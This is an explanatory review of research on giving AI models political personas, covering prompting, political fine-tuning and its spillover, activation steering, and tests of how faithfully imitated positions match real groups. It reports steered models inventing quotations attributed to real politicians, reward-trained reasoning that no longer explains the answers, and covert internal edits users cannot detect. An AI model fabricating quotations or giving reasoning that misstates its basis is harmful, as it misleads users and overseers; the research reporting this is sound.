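Personas that specified positions on two scales at once were harder for models to adopt. Bućan and colleagues asked for all four combinations of left or right economics with liberty or authority, plotted each model's four resulting positions on a square, and measured the area they enclosed. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen covered 31% to 39% of the square and reached all four quarters. Claude, DeepSeek and a small version of Gemini covered 13% to 15% and stayed near the middle, although each had moved a long way when the persona concerned a single scale. These figures are minimum estimates, because other personas might have moved the models further.

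Six of the seven models also came closer to the familiar pairings, left with liberty and right with authority, than to the unfamiliar ones. Grok showed no clear preference. The authoritarian right-wing persona also moved every model to the traditional side, even though it did not mention tradition or progress.

### What models will write

Choosing "strongly agree" is much easier than defending a view in prose. A forced-choice test also can't show whether a model would have refused to answer when the software allows only the listed answers, as in the study by Bernardelle and colleagues.

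In *POW*, short for "Political Overton Windows", Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) told 27 models to adopt eight extreme personas and write a short essay on each of the 62 Political Compass statements. They use the term for the range of views a model is willing to express. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged each essay's position on its statement. In a check on 248 essays, it matched human readers about 90% of the time on whether an essay agreed or disagreed.

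A model's window is measured as the share of the compass that its positions enclose, so the figures are not comparable with Bernardelle and colleagues' coverage figures. Windows ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and fewer than a third of the models covered more than half of the compass. Most would not or could not write from an extreme authoritarian position, left or right. They also rarely combined right-wing economics with social liberalism.

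This seems to contradict the forced-choice studies, in which the authoritarian right was easy to reach. The essay format explains some of the difference, because a model can decline, soften the argument or write against its persona. Newer models also tend to have wider windows. Llama's grew from 1.7% in version 2 to 14.8% in version 3 and 50.6% in version 4, and OpenAI's from 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for GPT-5 mini. Many of the most restricted models in the study are now obsolete. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception to the trend, covering only 1.3%.

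Debevc and colleagues tested newer open models in both formats. In the written version, the model composed an answer in its own words, then picked the option that best matched it. Refusals almost disappeared. The models had the most trouble with the authoritarian-left persona, but a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of its answers to social questions.

Ordinary writing tasks also produce one-sided text quite readily. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 gave more polarised answers to requests for writing help than to other requests. But a user's stance could shift an answer only up to a limit, which depended on the model's own lean on the topic. A student on one side of a debate may therefore get a more committed speech than her opponent.

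Models can also keep up an assigned position in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 argue for or against political proposals with real people, and all four changed some minds. Claude was the most persuasive overall, though GPT-5 matched it at turning supporters into opponents.

Role-play over several turns did little to shift models' politics in *PoliticsBench* (2026). Eight models went through 20 scenarios in four stages, and none moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. Explicitly telling a model what to believe seems to shift its politics much more than extended role-play does.

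### The positions that are hardest to reach

Instructions fall short most clearly when a model is told to take authoritarian-left positions. This table shows how often the two largest models in Debevc and colleagues' study answered in the direction that matched each persona. A score of 0.50 is chance.

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic, social | Qwen 3 32B: economic, social |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.79, 0.89 |
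| Libertarian right | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.83, 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.75 |

When given an authoritarian-left persona, both models gave strongly left-wing economic answers, but their social answers were authoritarian only about half the time. Both readily gave authoritarian answers when the persona was right-wing. Bernardelle and colleagues' figures show a similar gap. In five of their seven models, including all three large ones, unlabelled personas covered the authoritarian left less than any other quarter of the political compass.

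The Political Compass Test may be responsible for a good part of this. Its social scale treats belief in racial superiority and in "an eye for an eye" as authoritarian. Gemma 3 27B, writing as an authoritarian leftist, rejected the first in the name of socialist equality and the second on the grounds that crime has social causes. The test counted both answers as libertarian, but a communist official who wanted a one-party state might give the same answers. The test also includes a question on whether morality requires religion, and many authoritarian leftists would say no. A model that imitated such a person well would score low on authoritarianism.

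The test can't be the full explanation, because models also struggled with unusual combinations of opinions in Bućan and colleagues' study, which used another questionnaire. That questionnaire might link the same opinions together, but the models could equally have learned the links from their training data. If most people who write in favour of free markets also defend tradition, a model will tend to produce the two together. Models from seven companies changed their answers to much the same questions when given the same extreme persona, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be similar training text or similar post-training, but Bućan and colleagues could not distinguish between them from outside the models.

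Post-training is the usual explanation for a model's refusals. It probably explains some of the narrow windows in older models, but Debevc and colleagues saw almost no refusals in their study, so safety rules can't account for the absence of authoritarian-left positions in any simple way. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) raises the possibility that a model sometimes declines to argue a position because it hasn't learned enough about that position to reason from it.

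Some evidence suggests a milder effect that looks like post-training. One version of Debevc and colleagues' instructions told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the written test, this moved every model towards authority. When models had no persona, agreement rose most for the statements on racial superiority, the advantages of a one-party state and the accuracy of astrology. Since belief in astrology is not a forbidden political opinion, the instruction seems to have weakened a general habit of correcting dubious claims, which developers have good reason to train into an assistant. It did not reliably improve the personas, because playing one well also means rejecting some statements.

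Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same personas to a model before and after post-training, and the same questionnaire to people who hold the positions. If real authoritarian leftists also scored near the middle of the social scale, the cause would be the questionnaire. If the model could reach a position before post-training but not after, post-training would be the cause.

A more ordinary gap would probably affect more users. Bućan and colleagues also combined economic views with views on tradition and progress. All seven models came closer to the left-wing progressive and the right-wing traditionalist than to the two mixed types. One of Hall's readers gave "social progressive but economic conservative" as an example of what users might type. A model given that description is likely to drift towards one of the two unmixed types, so a company that offers a free-text box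 should test mixed positions like this one first.

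## How training and internal edits change a model's politics

Suppose a company wants a socially progressive, economically conservative assistant, but its model drifts from that mix even when prompted to hold it. The company can instead train the model further on text that takes the position, alter the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, or put several specialised models behind one assistant. Most of these methods affect the model more deeply than a prompt does, and they often cause unintended changes.

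### How political fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts with choosing texts. Someone who wants a free-market model might collect articles and book chapters by economists who oppose the minimum wage. They would then turn this material into questions and answers, since that is how people use an assistant. A chapter on youth unemployment might become the question "Should the minimum wage rise?" with a two-paragraph answer against it. People can write these pairs by hand, but often another language model writes most of them.

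Training software then goes through the pairs a few times, slightly adjusting the model's parameters at each pair to make the chosen answer more probable. Methods that need less computing power leave nearly all the parameters unchanged and train a small add-on. Finally, the developer tests the model on questions outside the training set, because a model can memorise answers without reflecting the view behind them on other questions.

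A variant trains the model on two answers to each question, one from the left and one from the right, so that it favours one side's answer and moves away from the other's. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a project that used this method on the open models Llama and Mistral.

### RightWingGPT and its siblings

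The best-known early example is RightWingGPT, described in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023). Rozado built it from a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to show how cheaply anyone could change a model's politics. Rozado wanted it to support the traditional family, low taxes, free markets, military intervention abroad, and some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime. That is one kind of conservatism, and many libertarians would reject its positions on military intervention and civil liberties.

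RightWingGPT's training set had 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political quizzes and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Another OpenAI model rephrased the questions to enlarge the set. The total was about 5,000 data points, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and tests. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-leaning answers on quizzes that Rozado had kept out of the training set.

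That result was less impressive than it sounds, because a model trained on several political quizzes ought to do well on another. The versions Rozado published in 2024 learned from broader material. RightWingGPT's training set now contained 31,848 snippets, including text from articles in *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. A left-wing counterpart, LeftWingGPT, had 34,434 snippets, including writing from *The Atlantic* and by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Both sets also included answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote on request. Training the pair cost about $2,000, according to an article quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*.

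When Rozado measured political slant in four ways in 2025, these two were the most slanted of the models tested. RightWingGPT's opinions had shifted more than its vocabulary, though. It used phrases favoured by Republicans only slightly more often than phrases favoured by Democrats.

The third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on the writings of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank. Its public website answered every question from the left, from the right, and with an attempt to integrate the two. This is close to Hall's side-by-side design, with a third answer added. Its creators, Rozado and McIntosh, admit that some of the integrating answers fall short. The answer meant to rise above both sides also follows the philosophy of a single organisation, which McIntosh cofounded.

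### Changes on topics outside the training

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but people still fine-tune models in much the same way. Newer research has focused on what else fine-tuning changes.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from the right, from the left and in a balanced way. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The training sets made from these answers all passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and food.

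A judging model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1. The shift is the average score after training minus the average before. The table gives the average shift on topics outside the training set, including for three smaller sets that resemble what a business might use.

| Training material | Questions | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
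| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

The last row is probably the most worrying for ordinary companies. Training a chatbot on 50 answers about hiring and performance reviews could shift its politics almost as far as training it on left-wing economics. A company's usual tests might not reveal the shift, since the models' scores on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started.

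Some answers were extreme. On leading questions about hard-right views, the extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after right-leaning economics training. It reached 0.65 in a model trained only to recommend things like country music. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person, but they have not established the cause. Word association may also play a part, because models with right-wing training became more likely to choose "right" over "left" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road.

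Judges from three other AI companies' model families, or other versions of the same family, gave very similar results, so the effect does not depend on one judge's slant. But the effect is smaller in some settings. In Google's open Gemma 3 12B, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an established set of survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and to 0.07 after left-wing training.

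Putting example answers in a prompt had a narrower effect than fine-tuning. When the researchers showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples, its economic answers moved most of the way to those of the fine-tuned model, but its answers on other topics moved much less. So a prompt may be more precise than training for a company that wants a free-market view only on wages.

Training on an unrelated topic doesn't always shift a model's politics in a predictable direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Both copies moved away from the original model in similar ways, rather than the Southern copy becoming conservative and the coastal copy liberal. For instance, the original almost always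 rated its support for gay marriage 9 out of 9, while both copies occasionally answered 1. When asked to explain a 1, the Southern copy sometimes defended it, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

Terry suggests that the copies had learned to state opinions in general, or had become less coherent. The results may differ from those of the music experiment because each training answer here was only the name of a team, while the music experiment used full answers, which gave the model more to infer a character from. Arya may give different answers to the same question for a similar reason, but nobody outside Gab knows how the company trained it.

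### Limiting the spillover

Mixing ordinary assistant conversations into the training set somewhat reduces the shift on other topics. When Graham and colleagues used equal amounts of economics material and ordinary conversations, the right-wing model shifted clearly on only two of ten other topics. The left-wing model kept about half of its shift and was still clearly to the left on all ten.

A more targeted approach is to find the parts of the model that affect its politics in general and stop training from changing them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four small open models on six topics, including crime, immigration and the economy. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the model's smallest computing units, in each left-right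 pair. About 4% of neurons differed strongly on every topic, and under 1% differed only on particular topics.

To check that these neurons affected the answers, the researchers copied their activity from a right-wing version into the original model. Copying the general neurons moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the neurons for one topic mostly moved answers on that topic. They then fine-tuned the models again with the general neurons frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spillover score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, and the model still learned the intended view on its training topic. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as 20%, but the score fell by about a third, and most of the spillover remained. When the training topic was science, the score fell only from 0.55 to 0.51.

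If a company wants an economically conservative, socially progressive assistant but trains it only on conservative economics, the assistant will probably become somewhat socially conservative too. It would be safer to include examples of both the economic and the social views, and to test the assistant on topics that neither set covers.

### Adding a political direction while the model answers

Developers can also change a model's politics without training it. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which draw in information from earlier words and each output a list of numbers. If these numbers differ consistently between liberal and conservative text, developers can shift them toward either pattern while the model writes.

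Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. They gave the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and recorded every head's output. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the output which side a text came from. The best head allowed 90% accuracy. They kept the 256 most informative heads and calculated a direction for each one:

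v = (μ_L − μ_C) / ‖μ_L − μ_C‖

Here μ_L is the head's average output for liberal texts and μ_C its average for conservative ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. While the model answers, the software changes the head's output:

new output = old output + α × σ × v

The number σ measures how much the head's output normally varies along this direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Subtracting the last term pushes the model towards the conservative side.

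This example uses two numbers per head, though real heads output many more. Suppose a head's average output is (4, 0) for liberal texts and (1, 4) for conservative ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, −0.8). If σ is 0.1 and α is 25, the push is 2.5 × (0.6, −0.8), or (1.5, −2). If the head outputs (2, 3) when a user asks about the minimum wage, the edit changes this to (3.5, 1), which is much closer to the liberal average. The software does the same in the other 255 heads.

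Before doing any steering, Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each instruction. Larger models tended to score further towards the libertarian left, and English answers were among the furthest in that direction. The smaller of two Aya models scored on the authoritarian right in Turkish. A model's default stance can therefore depend on the language of the question.

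They tested steering only on Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. In English, steering moved the answers in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. Directions learned from English texts also worked in the other four languages, but often made many answers unusable. The table gives the average number of unusable answers, out of 62 statements, with α at 25.

| Language | No edit | Pushed towards conservative | Pushed towards liberal |
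|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

Llama's position on the compass means little when half its responses to the test are refusals or irrelevant replies. An α of 25 is also a deliberately large push, moving each head 25 times as far as its usual variation along that direction. A company that tuned the strength in English could easily ship an assistant that works badly in Turkish.

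### What a push does to ordinary prose

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, steered the same Llama model while it wrote prose, using one direction in the model's overall activity at layer 18 of 32 instead of many attention heads. The direction came from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It correctly ranks a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time.

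Tam had the model complete sentences such as "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When Tam pushed the model left, it cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute on higher earnings for about 41 million workers. Pushed right, it cited a Cato Institute study that put the cost to an average family at about $1,200 a year. When Tam removed the direction, the model mentioned both the benefit to low-paid workers and possible job losses.

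The model also invented quotations. Even the weakest push to the right produced one from a Republican congressman about a "massive tax increase", which Tam could not trace to anything the congressman had said. Readers could easily believe these quotations because the people named were real and usually on the political side the quotation supported. A fixed political slant might be acceptable to users who chose it, but made-up quotations are not.

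Tam's examples also show that the method is imprecise. In two of the five she prints in full, pushing the model right did not produce a right-wing answer. It still opposed repealing Obamacare, and it argued that enlarging the Supreme Court would be constitutional. Removing the direction didn't guarantee neutrality either. With it removed, the model completed a sentence about Medicare for All by calling the policy a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or reappear in later layers after an edit.

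*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes learning a separate direction for each political dimension to make edits more precise. In principle, a developer could then push a model right on economics and left on social questions. How well that works depends on whether the model represents the two separately, and the general political neurons suggest that they partly overlap.

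### Several models behind one assistant

A company could use separate models for different viewpoints instead of building them all into one. Modular Pluralism, a framework Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs a main model with smaller ones that each represent a community. If a user asks for a trade unionist's view of the minimum wage, the main model picks the community model that fits best. If the user wants every side, all the community models answer, and the main model or a separate summariser combines their answers.

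The modular design makes it easier to add or repair one viewpoint without affecting the others. But the company has to maintain all these models and wait for several to respond, and Fu and colleagues criticise the framework for this complexity and delay. Their own small model, which learned to list many perspectives by itself, scored 19.1% higher than Modular Pluralism in relative terms. The summariser can also reduce the community models' diversity, since a single model selects what to keep.

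### Training a model to reason from a viewpoint

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Zhang, McKeown and Muresan of Columbia University tried to teach a single model to work out what a given viewpoint implies. The model receives a question and a perspective, writes out its reasoning, and chooses an answer. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so nobody has to show it how a liberal or a conservative reasons.

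They used two sets of questions. In Value Kaleidoscope, a model is given a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and has to determine whether a value such as the right to life supports it, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model has to identify the most common answer to a survey question in an American demographic group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
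|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, told to reason | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Modular Pluralism with Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | no comparison |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason | 76.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on answers alone | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewarded for correct answers | 81.1 | 72.3 |

Reward training gave the best results, but most of the gain on Value Kaleidoscope came from having any relevant training. Plain fine-tuning accounts for about 15 of the 19 points Llama gained. Zhang and colleagues at Columbia acknowledge that the comparison with Modular Pluralism is also a little unfair, because that framework can take on new questions without labelled examples. Zhang's method needs a correct answer for every training question, and it isn't obvious who could supply one when the question is how a Green would view a new wage law.

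The model's written reasoning became a worse guide to its answers. The researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the reasoning without the requested perspective and asked it to infer the answer. Claude was right 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA, compared with 90% and 95% when it read reasoning from the model that had copied GPT-4.1 mini's. In all 20 mismatches the researchers read, the reasoning weighed several perspectives. That may be good thinking, but a user who checks the reasoning behind a "conservative" answer could find a balanced discussion followed by an abrupt verdict.

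### Cost, precision and access

A small political group can afford to fine-tune a model, while an internal edit is more useful for strengthening, weakening or switching off a political slant.

| Method | Cost | How long it lasts | Precision | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From a few hundred dollars in Rozado's work | Until someone retrains the model | Good on the trained topic, poor elsewhere | Shifts on other topics, sometimes incoherence |
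| Internal edits | Little computing once the direction is known | Only while the software applies them | Uneven between topics and languages | Unusable answers, invented quotations |
| Several models | Training and running every extra model | As long as the models stay in place | Depends on the community models | Complexity and delay |
| Reward training for reasoning | 1,500 to 2,000 GPU hours for the Columbia experiments | Until someone retrains the model | Best of the methods the Columbia team compared | Reasoning that doesn't clearly lead to the answer |

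Anyone with a downloadable model and suitable hardware can use all four methods. Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a single graphics card. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer sells that as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, and they can't access its attention heads. Someone using the ChatGPT or Claude app can't use any of these methods and has to rely on instructions.

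Developers of closed models can use any of these methods, and users would be unlikely to notice. Unlike Grok's old system prompts, an internal edit leaves no text for reporters to compare. Gurgurov and colleagues say that companies should disclose when their products use the technique, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether a company had done so.

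## Whether an imitated position matches what its holders think

A model that moves right when a user asks for a conservative may still misrepresent conservatives. "Movement Is Not Fidelity", as Wu and Bodhwani put it. They suggest comparing the model with real people twice, before and after steering:

improvement = D(default answers, people's answers) − D(steered answers, people's answers)

D is the distance between two sets of answers. One simple version adds up the differences between their percentages and halves the total.

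Suppose 40% of Republican restaurant owners want a higher minimum wage, 40% don't and 20% are unsure. By default, a model answers 70% for, 20% against and 10% unsure, which is 30 points away from the owners' answers. Told to answer as a Republican restaurant owner, the model opposes the increase every time. It has moved in the right direction, but it is now 60 points away, so the improvement is −30. If it had answered 30% for, 50% against and 20% unsure, it would have been 10 points away.

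Most of the experiments with the Political Compass Test used invented personas and had no matching real people to compare them with, so they could measure only how the scores moved.

### Four parts of fidelity

How closely an imitated position matches what its holders think depends on whether it reproduces their average answer, the spread of their answers, and their reasons, and on whether they recognise the result as their own view.

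A group's average answer is the easiest to get right, but it can hide disagreement among its members. If half of a group rates a wage rise 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, but nobody in the group gave that answer.

Reasons matter because they determine what someone will say next. A restaurant owner may oppose a minimum wage rise because it would increase her payroll, while a libertarian opposes it because he thinks the state shouldn't set prices. She might welcome a taxpayer-funded wage subsidy, but he would probably object to that too. A libertarian persona with the owner's reasons would give the right answer for a libertarian on the minimum wage and the wrong one on the subsidy. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching people's answers doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons. Zhang and colleagues at Columbia,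 for instance, used reward training to teach a model to pick a group's most common survey answer, which doesn't test whether the model captures the group's reasons or the spread of its answers.

Recognition can't replace the other parts, because people may prefer a flattering description of themselves. Union members, for example, might happily accept a persona that leaves out their quarrels over immigration.

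### The ideological Turing test

To pass an ideological Turing test, someone must state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". The economist Bryan Caplan adapted it from the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed it in a post on Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones.

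Caplan, a libertarian, offered to take the test. He would join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question the group for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

The judges in this design hold the view being imitated. This matters because a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives, as one of Caplan's readers remarked. The hour of questions also tests whether the pretender knows the reasons behind the view, since someone who has only memorised its conclusions will struggle with the follow-ups.

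A company could test a trade unionist persona in the same way, with real trade unionists as both the other participants and the judges. The judges might spot the model by its tidy prose, though, so rewriting everyone's answers in one style would help.

Ordinary partisans can pass a short test of imitating the other side, so a model that passes one may know little more than the slogans. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, researchers randomly assigned members of both parties to write 100 words on why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, and each side could imitate the other convincingly. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, used a version of the test to measure how accurately 1,200 people represented their opponents' arguments on three topics in British politics.

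The test also judges one speaker at a time. A persona of a trade unionist could pass every time by giving the same convincing speech, and the test would not show that trade unionists disagree with each other. Checking whether imitations reflect that range of views requires a survey.

### Early attempts to imitate survey respondents

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 thousands of short first-person life stories drawn from real survey respondents and had it answer as each respondent. They proposed four criteria for judging the results, which they called "silicon samples": the output should pass for human writing, reveal the background the model was given, follow naturally from that background, and show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. None of these criteria requires members of a group to accept the output as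 their own view.

In one experiment, GPT-3 and human respondents each described Democrats or Republicans in four words, which are even easier to fake than 100. Argyle and colleagues then showed the lists to 2,873 people, who thought that humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance would give 33%.

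In another experiment, GPT-3 predicted how each respondent had voted for president. The table gives the correlation between its predictions and the votes respondents reported, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Moderates | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
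| Independents who lean to neither party | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The overall figures are impressive, but the life stories included each person's party and ideology, and a strong Republican's vote is not hard to guess. For independents in 2020, GPT-3 was right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were much less encouraging. They gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Their score takes account of the order of the options:

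match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose a question has four options and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always picks the last is three steps away and scores 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any unsteered model was. Santurkar and colleagues then steered the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, trying three kinds of prompt and counting whichever worked best. Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups, but they still matched some groups much better than others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden a 99% approval rating, which Santurkar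 and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberals.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues mostly predicted a choice between two candidates from a detailed profile, while Santurkar and colleagues tried to reproduce the full range of a group's opinions from little more than its name. Imitating a persona from a viewpoint menu is closer to the second task.

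Bisbee and colleagues then found problems even with detailed profiles. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) recounts that the models in that work got overall public opinion about right but not the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and that the results changed from model to model. The simulated answers also varied too little, so a pollster who used them to plan a real survey would expect more agreement than exists and might interview far too few people.

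By 2025 the optimists had become more careful. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) still call language models promising tools for social science, but stress the need to validate the models' output.

### Have newer models improved?

Shor and colleagues compared 18 models more recent than GPT-3 and its contemporaries with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. The models beat random guessing, and larger ones generally did better, but Shor and colleagues did not see progress fast enough to make the errors acceptable to a pollster soon.

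In one experiment, changing only the order of the facts in a respondent's profile could shift the estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. If a persona matches its group under one prompt, the match may therefore be due to chance.

The polling company Verasight and the analyst G. Elliott Morris got similar results in 2025. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), they report that models missed the real figures for Trump's approval and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 points. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 30 for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. For a later test, described in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit the questions, which reduces the concern that they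 picked ones models get wrong. The simulated sample still failed to match the answers of 2,000 American adults, on political and non-political questions alike.

The evidence is more mixed on whether simulated answers vary as much as human ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with the World Values Survey in Singapore and found that the simulated answers had only about 24% of the variance of the human answers. Every simulated respondent gave the same answer on political violence. The figure was 66% to 70% on homosexuality, which the models seem to have identified as a subject of current dispute in Singapore.

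*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), by contrast, reports that its models preserved the diversity of answers better than a conventional statistical model, scoring 0.84 to 0.85 against 0.72. They were less accurate about individuals, getting 52% of answers exactly right, six percentage points below the statistical model. Models evidently don't always produce too little variation. Whether they do probably depends on the questions and on how much information the model has about each respondent.

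Even when simulated answers vary as much as real ones, they may not reflect individual attitudes. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey and concluded that models rely on assumptions about a respondent's country. A simulated Swede might then differ from a simulated Pole in roughly the right way, while two simulated Swedes with opposite politics give similar answers.

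### Caricature and flattening

A model can flatten groups, by understating how much their members differ, and at the same time caricature them, by exaggerating how much the groups differ from each other. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans want a higher minimum wage, but a model imitating them has every Democrat say yes and every Republican say no. The disagreement within each party has disappeared, and the gap between the parties has grown from 30 points to 100.

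Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on a respondent's party and much less on other characteristics. They also cite earlier work in which a model exaggerated the difference between men's and women's views on the harms of misinformation.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking for caricature by including questions on which the groups hardly differ. If a model's simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree about something on which real ones agree, the difference comes from the model.

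Flattening can be harder to detect. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The model has dropped the view of one person in ten, but the distance between the two splits is only 10 points, which looks like a good match. Something like this happened in Verasight's test, where about 3% of people answered "don't know" and the models almost never did.

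Models are least accurate at imitating people with unusual combinations of views or characteristics. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Commercial models also had more trouble with personas that mixed views from left and right. Both results would follow if models relied mainly on the party or ideology that a description suggests. Surveys also have the fewest respondents from these groups, so the errors that are probably largest are also the hardest to measure.

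### Drift in long debates

A persona may represent a position accurately at first and then drift away from it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which simulated partisans drifted back towards the model's own leanings during a debate. This may be because the persona is only a few lines at the start of the conversation, while the rest is a growing body of text that the model wrote itself. A user could then be reading answers labelled "trade unionist" that no longer reflect a trade unionist's views.

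The evidence for drift is limited, and the models in that study are old. Newer models can argue an assigned side well enough to change people's minds, but they may still misrepresent what people on that side think. A developer could check for drift by asking a persona the same survey questions at the start and end of a long conversation.

Anthis and colleagues ran into a related problem when they had agents represent simulated Americans in 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Their quick agreement may not be drift, since the simulated people were easily satisfied from the start and the topic isn't partisan. But real groups rarely agree so fast. The researchers got real disagreement only after they switched the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less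 for another.

### Agents that speak for one person

An agent that represents a particular person can ask what she thinks, so it has less need of stereotypes. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this with 746 Americans in a study published in November 2026. Each participant went through three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities:

- joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other people
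- giving an interview to an agent, which then took their place in the discussion
- giving an interview to a single AI, which wrote the budget by itself

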